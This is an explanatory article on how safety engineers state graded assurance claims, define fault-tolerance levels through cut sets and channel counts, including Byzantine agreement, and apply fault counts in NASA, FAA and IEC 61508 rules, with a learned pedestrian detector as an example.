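# Graded assurance claims for learned components in safety-critical systems

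## What does it mean to claim a level of assurance?

In safety engineering, *assurance* is the work of giving good reasons to believe that a system, such as an aircraft's flight controls or a car's brakes, will never or only very rarely cause serious harm. Some harms are worse than others, so engineers state their claims at ranked levels, with higher levels requiring stronger evidence. A common way to rank a system is to count how many faults it can suffer and still be safe. This method was developed for hardware, where parts break. Many newer systems also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of a written design, and it is much less clear what to count in them.

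In a car that must brake automatically for people in its path, sensors in the hydraulic lines measure brake pressure, and a neural network trained on images detects the pedestrians. The sensors are conventional parts that engineers designed and can draw. If either the sensors or the network goes badly wrong at the wrong moment, the car hits someone.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The US standards agency NIST defines assurance, in wording adapted from an international standard, as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. For safety, the claim has to include a bound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, ask for a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some limit, such as one in a million demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. For a car that must avoid pedestrians, each person who steps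 into its path is a demand. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes learned systems more reliable, but they do not count it as assurance until somebody can justify the bound.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, an assessor might be 95 per cent confident that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, meaning that the assessor expects to be wrong one time in twenty. A brake system can be very safe, but if there is little evidence of this, nobody is entitled to claim much about its safety.

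Engineers set out the justification in an assurance case (or safety case, when the claims concern safety). ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary standard, lists the essential parts of an assurance case as claims and the argument and evidence that support them. For the car, the top claim might be that in daylight, on town roads, it fails to brake for a person in its path no more than once in a stated number of demands. Smaller claims about the pressure sensors, the brake controller and the detector support that claim. Test records, design reviews and measurements support the smallest claims, and the argument explains why the smaller claims together are enough for the larger one.

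Much of the skill in building or reviewing an assurance case is looking for flaws that would undo the argument. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) borrows an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two, and it is two, but the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, though the reason is worthless. Test results can mislead in the same way if engineers tested a different version of the software from the one in the car. Rushby calls such flaws defeaters. He would accept a case only when its builders and reviewers have searched so thoroughly that they can imagine no new information that would change their verdict. He concedes that meeting even this high standard gives confidence but not certainty.

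### From fault to failure

To say what might go wrong, engineers need separate words for the cause, its effect inside the system and what happens outside. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions, which followed more than twenty years of discussion among specialists. A fault is the cause. An error is the incorrect state or value that the fault produces inside the system. A failure is the system's departure from the behaviour it should show.

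Suppose the insulation inside one of a car's brake-pressure sensors cracks. The crack is a fault, and engineers call it dormant while it has no effect. Months later, moisture gets into the crack, and the sensor reports 80 bar when the true pressure is 40. The brake controller now holds a wrong value, which is an error. If the car is cruising on an empty road, the error may have no consequences, because the controller is not using the value and a correct reading may soon replace it. If a child runs out at that moment, the controller stops building pressure too early and the car does not stop in time, which is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues explain that this chain repeats at every scale. The sensor's wrong reading is a failure of the sensor and a fault in the brake system that contains it, and a failure of the brake system is a fault in the car.

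The cracked insulation is a random fault, a physical breakdown that nobody can predict in a single sensor but whose rate a manufacturer can measure over many thousands of them. If an engineer typed the wrong conversion factor into the sensor's software, every copy would leave the factory with that mistake and give the same wrong reading in the same circumstances. This is a systematic fault. Replacing the sensor does not fix it, because the replacement has the same fault, so somebody has to change the design. The boundary between the two kinds of fault is not entirely clear. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, ties random hardware failures to degradation of the hardware. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018), a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, calls that definition incomplete and gives the example of a few stray photons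 changing a bit in memory, which wears nothing out.

A redundant part protects against random, independent faults but not against a systematic fault it shares with the original. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand demands, independently of each other, both fail together about once in a million. If both use the same wrong conversion factor, the second sensor gives no protection against that error. Ron Bell, who chaired the international working group on functional safety, regarded systematic faults and common-cause failures (several redundant parts failing from one cause, such as a shared power supply) as the limit on how much safety a design can achieve. The textbook remedy is to build the second channel, or redundant path, in a different technology or programming language. Bell relayed the concern that most software mistakes are in the specification, which both channels follow.

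Engineers combine three strategies for dealing with faults and their consequences. Fault avoidance keeps faults out of the system through careful design, review and checking. Fault tolerance stops errors caused by the remaining faults from becoming failures, for example by comparing three pressure readings and discarding the odd one out. If a failure still happens, failure management steers it towards a harmless outcome, for example by stopping a defective train on the track. A gap in this work can be fatal, as in the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the airliner's makers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor.

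Conventional critical systems rely mainly on fault avoidance and use fault tolerance largely for hardware failures. For learned components, Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on tolerance instead, because they hold that nobody yet understands the inside of a trained network well enough to argue that it is free of faults. Tolerance, however, requires a statement of correct behaviour clear enough for something to recognise an error when it occurs.

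### Why claims come in grades

Engineers define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so more severe harms must be rarer to keep risk low. US civil aviation regulations sort failure conditions by severity, from "no effect" to "catastrophic". The official guidance that Rushby summarises suggests limits of about one per billion flight hours for catastrophic conditions, one per ten million for hazardous ones and one per hundred thousand for the next level down.

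Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without one. Bloomfield and Rushby use this rule to calculate that supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

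The way out is to examine how people designed and built the system as well as how it behaves under test. Rushby expresses the relation as a product:

P(failure on a demand) = P(failure, if the system has faults) × (1 − P(the system has no faults))

Testing helps estimate the probability that a system fails if it has faults, and examining the design helps estimate the probability that it has any. Multiplying the two gives the probability of failure. According to Rushby, early regulators of nuclear protection systems assumed that faults were present and typically required testing to show fewer than one failure in a thousand demands. If they had accepted 90 per cent confidence, from examining the design, that the system had no faults, testing to one in a hundred would have supported the same figure, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. No believable pair of values gives one in a billion per hour, so Rushby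 explains the success of aircraft certification by strong confidence that critical faults are absent, together with a record of safe flights that lengthens as the fleet grows.

Reaching a higher level of assurance usually takes more than running additional tests. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that critical systems need different methods of development and justification, and that trying harder with everyday methods will not turn an everyday system into a critical one.

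Familiar schemes use letters or numbers to rank how much confidence a function needs, given what its failure would do. In civil aviation, Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level D covers software whose failure would be minor. Level A has 71 objectives that may require evidence, and Level D has 26. Industrial protection systems use Safety Integrity Levels 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. In the draft of IEC 61508 that Bell describes, a Level 1 function may fail between one in ten and one in a hundred times it is needed, and a Level 4 function between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Cars also use the letters A to D, but with D the strictest. People use the same label for the level a function needs and the level its makers have shown it meets, so the two are easy to confuse.

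### A component that learns

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency braking system much like the example car's and published it with its safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians in an industry-grade simulator. Its learned pedestrian detector is a deep neural network, whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like, developers gather images with a box marked around each pedestrian. SMIRK's images come from a simulator. A training procedure runs the images through the network, measures how far the network's boxes are from the marked ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, repeating this many times. The developers hold back other images. They use some to check the network during development and a final set, which must not have influenced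 the training in any way, to verify the finished network.

SMIRK's detector uses a well-established design called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which divides each image into a grid. For every cell, the network proposes boxes that may contain an object, gives each a confidence score and estimates the type of object. The software then removes redundant boxes by checking how far they overlap. The rest of the car receives a list of boxes with labels and scores, and an engineer has to decide how high a score must be before the car treats a box as a person. If the threshold is too low, the car brakes for shadows, and if it is too high, the car misses people. A score of 0.9 is a number that the network computed, not confidence in the assurance sense, which requires a justification.

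Assuring a component of this kind is laborious. Borg and colleagues assembled 34 items of evidence for one detector and report that the safety case was large even though the operating domain (the stated conditions in which a system should work) was deliberately minimal.

An engineer can fit three brake-pressure sensors, disable any one of them on a test bench and show that the car still stops. The detector can miss a pedestrian while every chip works and every line of code does what its author intended, and it may find the same person in the next frame. The missed pedestrian is an error, a wrong value inside the car that may or may not lead to a collision, but an investigator might find no broken part behind it. The car industry already separates hazards caused by malfunction from hazards caused by a system that works as designed but whose perception is not good enough. It is unclear whether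 "tolerates one fault" can mean the same thing for the detector as it does for the sensors.

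## How can a level be defined by the number of faults a system tolerates?

Suppose the example car has three brake-pressure sensors and its controller uses the middle of their three readings. If one sensor sticks at 200 bar while the true pressure is 80, the middle reading is still about 80. If two sensors stick at 200, the controller uses 200 and gets the braking wrong. This arrangement therefore tolerates one fault. To define a level this way, an engineer must first list the units that can go wrong, here the three sensors. The engineer must also choose a fault model, which states how a faulty unit may behave, and a safety property, which is a statement that has to stay true. In this case, the fault model lets a faulty sensor report any pressure, and the safety property could be "the value the controller uses is within 2 bar of the real pressure".

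The system has level k if the safety property holds under every combination of at most k faulty units, whatever those units do within the fault model. In symbols, with F standing for a set of faulty units and |F| for the number of units in it:

level k: for every F with |F| ≤ k, the safety property holds

The fault tolerance number is the largest k for which this is true, which is 1 for the three sensors. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) gives nearly the same definition for computer systems, but adds a time limit by requiring that no more than a given number of components become faulty "during some interval of interest", such as one flight. A system may happen to keep working after more faults than that, but nobody can guarantee it.

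Even level 0 requires the property to hold when no unit is faulty, so a system that can cause the harm with every unit working does not reach it.

The levels form a ranking because each one includes those below it. If the car is safe under every combination of up to two faults, it is also safe under every single fault. The ranking holds only when the list of units, the fault model and the safety property are fixed. If all three sensors sit on one circuit board, the car is at level 1 when each sensor counts as a unit but at level 0 when the whole board counts as one.

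### The smallest set of faults that causes the hazard

Engineers often find k by working backwards from the hazard. They draw a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top, component failures at the bottom, and gates in between that show how failures combine. A failure passes up through an AND gate only if everything beneath the gate fails, and through an OR gate if anything beneath it fails. A cut set is a set of component failures that together cause the hazard, and it is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent the hazard.

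*Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey by Ruijters and Stoelinga, uses the example of a computer with two processors, three memory units, one power supply and one bus (the wiring that connects the parts). The computer needs one working processor and two working memory units. Its minimal cut sets are both processors together, any two of the memory units, the power supply alone and the bus alone. The computer has level 0, despite its spare processor and spare memory, because a fault in the bus alone would stop it. If its designers added a second bus and gave each processor its own power supply, the smallest cut sets would have two members and the computer would have level 1.

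The fault tolerance number is one less than the size of the smallest cut set. If the smallest cut set has k + 1 members, no combination of k faults causes the hazard, so the system has level k. The k + 1 faults in the cut set together do cause it, so the system does not have level k + 1.

In an ordinary fault tree, adding another failure to a cut set always gives another cut set, so a further failure never makes the system safe again. To confirm level 2 for a system of twenty units, an engineer can therefore check the 190 possible pairs of faults and skip the single faults. In some trees an extra failure does make the system safe again, but Ruijters and Stoelinga note that such trees often indicate a mistake in the model.

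### How many channels a level needs

The same hardware can have different levels under different fault models. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives an example with two amplifiers in parallel. If one amplifier fails "open", the other keeps the system working. If one fails "short", the system fails. The pair has level 1 if amplifiers can only fail open and level 0 if they can also fail short. NASA assumes that 90 per cent of failures are open, 5 per cent are shorts and 5 per cent belong to 28 other kinds, which it cautiously treats as fatal to the system. If each amplifier fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a single failure brings the system down is about 2 in 10,000. The chance that both amplifiers independently fail open is below one in a million.

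The easiest case for redundant channels is when a failed channel stops and the others can detect this, which Schneider calls fail-stop behaviour. Level k then needs k + 1 channels. After k failures one channel remains, and its output is correct because a faulty channel produces no output under this fault model. With only k channels, k failures would leave none.

A faulty channel may instead keep running and produce wrong values. Suppose a voter, which the engineers trust not to fail, picks the majority output. With 2k + 1 channels, k faults leave k + 1 correct channels, which outnumber the faulty ones even if those all produce the same wrong value. With 2k channels, the voter could receive k copies each of two values, with nothing in the values to show which was right. NASA's *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) describes four computers that decide whether to release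 a parachute. If two good computers output "true" and two faulty ones output "false", the voting logic could easily choose wrongly.

Real sensors rarely agree to the last digit, so for pressure readings engineers can take the middle value instead of the majority. Tolerating k faults still takes 2k + 1 sensors. If the middle reading comes from a faulty sensor, at most k − 1 of the other sensors are faulty. There are k readings on each side of the middle one, so each side includes at least one from a working sensor, and the controller's value lies between two good readings.

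The assumption that the voter can be trusted is a large one. Butler points out that voting often runs as software on the redundant computers themselves and can introduce errors of its own. In flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter aircraft, most of the problems found were defects in the redundancy management logic.

### When a faulty unit sends different values to different receivers

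If several computers each do their own voting, with no single trusted voter, another kind of fault becomes dangerous. A faulty sensor may put a marginal voltage on a wire, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1, so two healthy computers work from different inputs. In Butler's example, the true value is 177, two good input channels supply 176 and 177, and a faulty one sends 207 to one computer and 7 to another. The first computer takes 177 as its middle value and the second takes 176. If the system then checks that their outputs match exactly, it can identify a healthy computer as the broken one.

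Engineers call these Byzantine faults, after the story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The commander stands for the unit that supplies a value, the lieutenants for the computers that use it, and the traitors for faulty units.

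With three generals, a single traitor is enough to defeat any method. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him that the order was "retreat". If the commander is loyal and the second lieutenant is lying, the first lieutenant must attack. But the commander could instead be the traitor and have sent "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, even if the first lieutenant reports "attack". So when a traitorous commander sends these conflicting orders, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, which breaks the rule that they must obey the same order.

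Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal reasoning like this, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They rely on their earlier paper, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, for the rigorous version. Lamport later recalled that, before that paper, people generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate one fault.

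The argument extends to k traitors. Suppose a method worked for 3k generals, k of them traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of k generals. A single traitor among the three would control only k parts, which the method can handle, so the three would reach agreement. But three generals can't be guaranteed to reach agreement when one is a traitor, so no such method exists, and level k needs at least 3k + 1 participants.

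Four generals can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order, each lieutenant repeats what he heard to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three orders he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants repeat his orders honestly, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same choice. In general, as Pease and colleagues show, 3k + 1 participants can reach agreement despite k faulty ones among them by exchanging messages in k + 1 rounds.

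The limit depends on a traitor being able to misreport what he heard. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, three generals can cope with one traitor, because a commander who signs two different orders reveals that he is the traitor. Pease and colleagues add that when faults are random instead of malicious, a code that suitably scrambles the data can replace a signature. Signatures let the channels agree on an input, but a system still needs 2k + 1 channels to outvote wrong results computed from that input.

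Engineers can also save money by making some of the participants very simple. Butler describes a computer from Draper Laboratory, a US engineering organisation, that withstands one Byzantine fault with three full processors and three small relay circuits of about 50 logic gates each. Tolerating these faults matters in practice because they occur in real systems. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, by Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, draws on observations of such failures and reports that many misconceptions about them persist.

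| How a faulty channel may behave | Channels needed for level k | For level 1 | For level 2 | Level of three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls silent, and the others detect it | k + 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Produces a wrong value, with a trusted voter | 2k + 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Sends different values to different receivers | 3k + 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

### Two sensors out of three

The car's three sensors are the channels of a two-out-of-three group, which works as long as at least two channels work. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, gives the general rule that a group needing m working channels out of n tolerates n − m failures. The sensor group therefore tolerates 3 − 2 = 1 failure.

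If p is the chance that one sensor fails on a demand, and the sensors fail independently, the group loses its function when exactly two sensors fail or when all three do. There are three possible pairs, so:

P(function lost) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p at 1 in 1,000, this comes to 0.000002998, or about 3 failures in a million demands. A single sensor would fail 1,000 times in a million demands, over 300 times as often as the group.

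Once one sensor has failed, if the controller still requires two sensors to agree, a fault in either of the remaining two disables the function. The chance of that is 2p − p², or about 2 in 1,000, roughly twice the chance of failure with a single sensor. The group has level 0 until somebody repairs the broken sensor.

### What a fault count takes for granted

A fault count has a clear meaning only under five conditions. Engineers must be able to list the units, and each unit must be either working or failed. Faults must be independent, and each must stay inside its unit. The system or its maintainers must detect and repair each fault before the next one arrives.

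A unit missing from the list cannot appear in any cut set. If the three pressure sensors share a power supply that nobody listed, the analysis will assign level 1 to a system whose true level is 0.

Fault trees use events that either happen or do not, such as "valve does not open". NASA's handbook notes that a valve that opens partway is hard to model because it could open by any amount. Engineers usually deal with this by writing a specification. Schneider counts a component as faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification, so a pressure sensor with a permitted error of 2 bar is working when its error is 1.9 bar and faulty when its error is 2.1 bar. The line is somewhat arbitrary, but two people with the same measurements will put the sensor on the same side of it.

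To keep a fault from spreading, engineers divide the system into what Butler calls fault containment regions. Each region keeps working correctly whatever goes wrong outside it. Engineers place the regions apart, isolate them electrically and give each its own power supply, so that a fault in one supply or an impact in one place does not disable them all. A cabinet with three computers that share one power supply may be only one region.

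The definition of a level does not require faults to be independent. A system with level 1 is safe under any single fault, even if faults tend to occur together. But how much protection this gives depends on whether faults are independent, and the figure of 3 in a million was calculated assuming that they are. Where common-cause failures are likely, for example from a lightning strike or a compiler error, a system that tolerates one fault may have a second fault almost as often as a first.

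Repair matters because faults accumulate, and a dormant one can stay hidden until the driver needs the brakes. Butler calls a system "N fault tolerant" if it still works after N successive faults, with enough time between them for it to stop using the faulty unit. So four computers that drop a faulty one and continue as three can tolerate two faults. If both faults arrive at once, outvoting them takes five computers. A "two-fault-tolerant" system could therefore have either four computers or five, and anyone relying on the term needs to know what timing it assumes.

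A system that tolerates one failure at a time but recovers quickly can be safer than one that tolerates six and never recovers. Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012) show this in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* with the example of an aircraft that operates for 20 hours, has a component failure every 10 hours on average and needs 36 seconds to recover from each one. If it could tolerate six failures over the flight but never recovered from any, it would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding that limit. If it could tolerate only one failure at a time but recovered fully after each, the chance of a second failure during a recovery would be about 0.2 per cent.

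### A check that needs no failure rates

Engineers like fault counts because they can check them from the design. With the drawings and the fault model, they can find the smallest cut set before anyone builds a part and without knowing how often the parts fail. Failure rates can be hard to obtain for new equipment, and people can argue about them for a long time.

Schneider gives two more reasons for counting tolerated faults. Stating that a system tolerates k faults makes explicit what must be true for it to work correctly, while quoting an average time between failures does not. The count also measures what the architecture contributes, because a designer cannot raise it by using more reliable parts, such as better sensors.

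Butler calls the number of faults tolerated "very crude" and would rather specify a probability of system failure, because a system that tolerates two faults can be less reliable than one that tolerates one. For example, five sensors with a majority vote tolerate two faults, but if each sensor fails once in 50 demands, the group loses its function about 78 times in a million. The three better sensors tolerate only one fault but lose their function about 3 times in a million.

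The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Schneider says that engineers typically choose the number of faults to tolerate based on how reliable the components are. They need at least rough failure rates to decide whether to tolerate one fault or two. A reviewer who doubts those rates can still confirm from the drawings that the design tolerates the chosen number of faults, provided the five conditions hold.

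## How do hardware safety rules use fault counts?

Spaceflight, aviation, the process industry, machinery and nuclear power all have safety rules that include a fault count. The rules differ in the number they set and in how they define a single fault, and each combines the count with other requirements. Engineers in several of these fields call the count "failure tolerance", because they count failed components.

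### Spaceflight: from two faults to at least one

NASA certifies a spacecraft as "human-rated" before it carries a crew. In 1998 its rule required every system essential to crew safety to tolerate two faults. Where that was impractical, designers still had to ensure that no single failure could cause the loss of the crew. The 2003 version removed this exception and required that no two failures cause death or permanent disability, and the 2005 version kept almost the same wording. In 2008 NASA lowered the minimum to one fault, with an analysis of each design to decide whether a system needed to tolerate more.

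A 2011 NASA review of the rule's history traces the change to two programmes. The Orbital Space Plane was to carry crews on the Delta IV and Atlas V, commercial rockets already in use, whereas the Saturn V and the Space Shuttle had been designed exclusively for human flight. The Mercury and Gemini programmes of the 1960s had also used existing rockets, with some redundancy added. The 2005 version therefore allowed exceptions, for example where a further layer of tolerance was impractical or no longer reduced the risk. Designers started from a requirement to tolerate two faults and had to justify tolerating fewer.

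The second programme, Constellation, was developing a rocket called Ares and a crew capsule called Orion. Its engineers interpreted the 2005 rule very strictly, and many of Orion's systems had three or four separate strings, or parallel channels, which made the capsule's existing weight problem worse. Historical data on launchers showed that tolerating one fault instead of none markedly improved reliability, but that tolerating two instead of one improved it very little in some cases.

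Common-cause failures are one likely reason for this pattern. Suppose a single channel fails 1,000 times in a million flights, and one in a hundred of those failures comes from a cause that would disable every channel. With two channels, either of which is enough, the function fails about 11 times in a million flights, 10 from the common cause and about 1 from independent failures of both channels. A third channel nearly eliminates the independent failures but leaves the 10 from the common cause. The second channel therefore cuts failures by a factor of about 90, while the third cuts the remaining failures by only about a tenth.

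This pattern may not hold for every spacecraft. A launcher operates for minutes, while a capsule or habitat may operate for months with little chance of repair, so a second independent fault has much more time to occur.

After the 2008 change, Orion's designers started with tolerance of one fault and added redundancy where the mission and the reliability goals required it. This gave two-fault tolerance in the key high-risk systems, including the avionics (the flight computers, data networks and related electronics). In critical systems that stayed at one-fault tolerance, they connected the redundant strings to each other so that the system could still work in a degraded way after a second failure. For the riskiest systems, the result was close to what the old rule required. The main change was that designers now had to justify each added layer of redundancy instead of each missing one.

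### What NASA counts today

The current rule is in NASA-STD-8719.29, which NASA (2023) published as a direct transfer of the existing requirements. It requires a crewed space system to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event, which includes the death or permanent disability of anyone on board. Some parts are exempt, notably structures such as pressure vessel walls, which must meet strength margins instead.

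Emergency equipment does not add to the count. A fire extinguisher may save the crew, but the fire has already started and may be too big for it. NASA treats a launch abort, in which the capsule escapes from a failing rocket, the same way because the abort does not prevent the rocket from exploding. The 2005 rule was unclear about aborts, and the avionics on Ares had either three or four strings depending on whether an abort counted. Ending a mission early with the normal systems does count, because the crew comes home before anything catastrophic happens.

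NASA also counts human mistakes. Its 2003 rule required that two human errors, or one error and one failure, could not kill or permanently disable anyone. Errors included both wrong actions and failures to act. NASA's Crew Office objected that some of the resulting protections on the International Space Station were overbearing and did little for safety, and that a more complicated system leads to other errors. The 2005 version covered only inadvertent actions, such as pressing the wrong switch, and the 2008 version reduced the minimum from two to one. The current standard also requires the system to tolerate an inadvertent action when any single component has already failed, so a spacecraft that meets only the minimum for hardware must still survive some pairs of events.

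The count depends heavily on the definition of a component. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), guidance from NASA engineers, treats a whole computer, network switch or power bus as one component, so a designer can't claim tolerance of one fault by showing that the computer survives the loss of one chip. Unless NASA agrees otherwise, the designer also can't assume that failed components behave in a convenient way or that failures arrive one at a time. The system also has to cope with the normal effects of being in space. If radiation briefly upsets a computer after another component has failed, the designer can't ignore the upset by counting it as a second failure.

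Hodson and colleagues wrote the guidance because they saw a "disconcerting trend" of designers misunderstanding these requirements. Some reused a design from an uncrewed vehicle without the analysis needed for a crewed one. Others checked what happens when a component goes silent but not when it does something wrong, such as firing a thruster at the wrong moment. The same hardware can tolerate fewer faults when failed components send wrong values than when they fall silent (see the previous section).

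### Should a rule set a count or a probability?

NASA engineers have long argued about whether the rule should prescribe a fault count. Some would replace the count with a reliability requirement, which sets the highest acceptable probability of losing the crew and lets designers decide how to meet it. Others prefer full two-fault tolerance, as on the Shuttle and the International Space Station.

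Supporters of the reliability approach can cite the launcher data and the drawbacks of redundancy. Extra channels add mass, use power and make the system more complex, and NASA's current standard acknowledges that this can make the whole spacecraft less safe. A fixed fault count can also add weight in one place when the greater danger is elsewhere.

It is difficult to show that a design meets a probability target. The 1998 rule required the probability of returning the crew safely over the life of a programme to exceed 0.99. The 2003 version removed the number. Engineers had found it hard to quantify the conditions a crew would face in an abort during launch, and studies for the Orbital Space Plane suggested that 99 per cent could probably not be achieved. NASA said in its 2011 review that some prescriptive requirements were still appropriate because nobody could validate an analysis driven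 by reliability alone.

NASA's 2023 standard requires a space system to tolerate a minimum number of faults and to meet limits on the probability of losing the crew. It warns that calculated probabilities are not enough by themselves to establish that a system is safe. Hodson and colleagues explain that the minimum fault count prevents a designer from claiming that a component is too reliable to fail. The reliability requirement, in turn, ensures that there is enough redundancy, and it may force the designer to tolerate more faults than the minimum.

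NASA has kept this combination for new systems that will take crews beyond low Earth orbit. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) requires tolerance of at least one failure and sets limits on the probabilities of losing the crew and losing the mission. It allows some exceptions to the failure-tolerance requirement where extensive testing demonstrates the required reliability. An exception needs the agreement of NASA's independent technical authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center, who agrees to the risk on the crew's behalf.

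### Aviation: one failure, whatever its probability

Early aircraft designers worked to a "single fault" criterion. As flight came to depend on more systems, and those systems became more complex, regulators added limits on the probability of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now applies both requirements to large airliners, in section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations. A catastrophic failure condition, which normally means the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths, must not result from any single failure. It must also be "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

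The first requirement is the fault count. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, tells engineers to assume that any single component may fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability". Even a valve calculated to fail only once in a trillion hours can't be the only thing preventing a crash. The FAA accepts a narrow exception for a failure that any knowledgeable and experienced person would agree would not happen, but engineers may not use probability calculations to argue for it.

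The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of each other. If a burst pipe could disable three redundant computers in the same bay, the loss of all three counts as one failure.

The billionth comes from the work to certify Concorde. British regulators wanted the total probability of all catastrophic conditions caused by the aircraft's systems to be no more than one in ten million per flight hour. Adding up every possible hazard would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

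0.0000001 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the one-in-a-billion figure. The assumption of a hundred conditions was a convenience, and the FAA defends the figure mainly by pointing to the good safety record of aircraft designed under the combined rules. It does not present the figure as a target for the accident rate. Component failure data are seldom precise, so for conditions this rare the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit. But a calculated value below the limit is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur.

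Both requirements were in place before 2024, but they left a gap. A backup can have what the FAA calls a latent failure, one that nothing detects or announces when it happens. The aircraft is then one failure away from catastrophe, although it was designed to tolerate a single fault. If the main system is reliable enough, the average probability of catastrophe across the fleet can still be below one in a billion while some aircraft fly for months without a working backup.

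The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect in September 2024, deals with this directly. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, and otherwise keep the time they remain hidden to a minimum. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show three further things:

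- Adding more fault tolerance is impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", or about one in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
- The hidden failures that could combine with any given second failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The FAA's guidance gives an example of a pair of failures, one of which is hidden. The hidden failure occurs about four times in a million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present reaches 4 in 1,000 by the end of that interval. The other failure has a probability of 1 in 4 million during a flight of two and a half hours, so the probability of both is one in a billion. The design still breaks the new rule because 4 in 1,000 is above the limit for hidden failures. Checking every 250 hours would lower this to 1 in 1,000.

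In another pair from the same example, the hidden failure has a probability of only 1 in 100,000. The second failure occurs twice in 100,000 hours, double the limit for an aircraft that already has a hidden failure. Although the pair's combined probability is only one in two billion, it also breaks the rule.

The old limit still applies. A design that just met both new limits would have a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100,000 per hour, or 1 in 100 million per hour, which is ten times the old limit. A design therefore has to do better than at least one of the new limits.

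The FAA had proposed applying the limit of 1 in 1,000 to every significant latent (hidden) failure. Manufacturers and foreign regulators objected, partly because Europe had adopted a different version in 2020, and the FAA moved the general limit into its guidance as one way to comply. It also added an exception that the avionics company Garmin had requested. A manufacturer need not eliminate or minimise a hidden failure if the system would still meet the rules for catastrophic and hazardous conditions with that failure already present. For catastrophic conditions, this in effect requires the system to tolerate the hidden failure plus any other single failure.

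### The process industry: exchanging faults for self-checks

Chemical plants, refineries and similar sites use automatic protection systems that, for example, close a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for such systems, a hardware fault tolerance of N means that N + 1 is the smallest number of faults that could cause the loss of the safety function. This matches the definition of a level from the smallest cut set. A single pressure transmitter has a hardware fault tolerance of 0, a two-out-of-three group has 1, and a group of three in which any one transmitter can close the valve has 2.

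The standard does not set one count for everyone. Under its main method, the highest Safety Integrity Level that a design may claim depends on the count and on a second number, the safe failure fraction. Engineers first divide a device's failures into three groups. A safe failure pushes the plant towards a shutdown that it did not need. A dangerous detected failure would stop the protection from working, but the device's self-checks find it. A dangerous undetected failure also stops the protection from working, and nothing reveals it. The fraction is then:

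safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (all three groups)

Suppose a transmitter has 1,000 failures per billion hours, of which 400 are safe, 520 are dangerous but detected, and 80 are dangerous and undetected. Its safe failure fraction is (400 + 520) ÷ 1,000, or 92 per cent.

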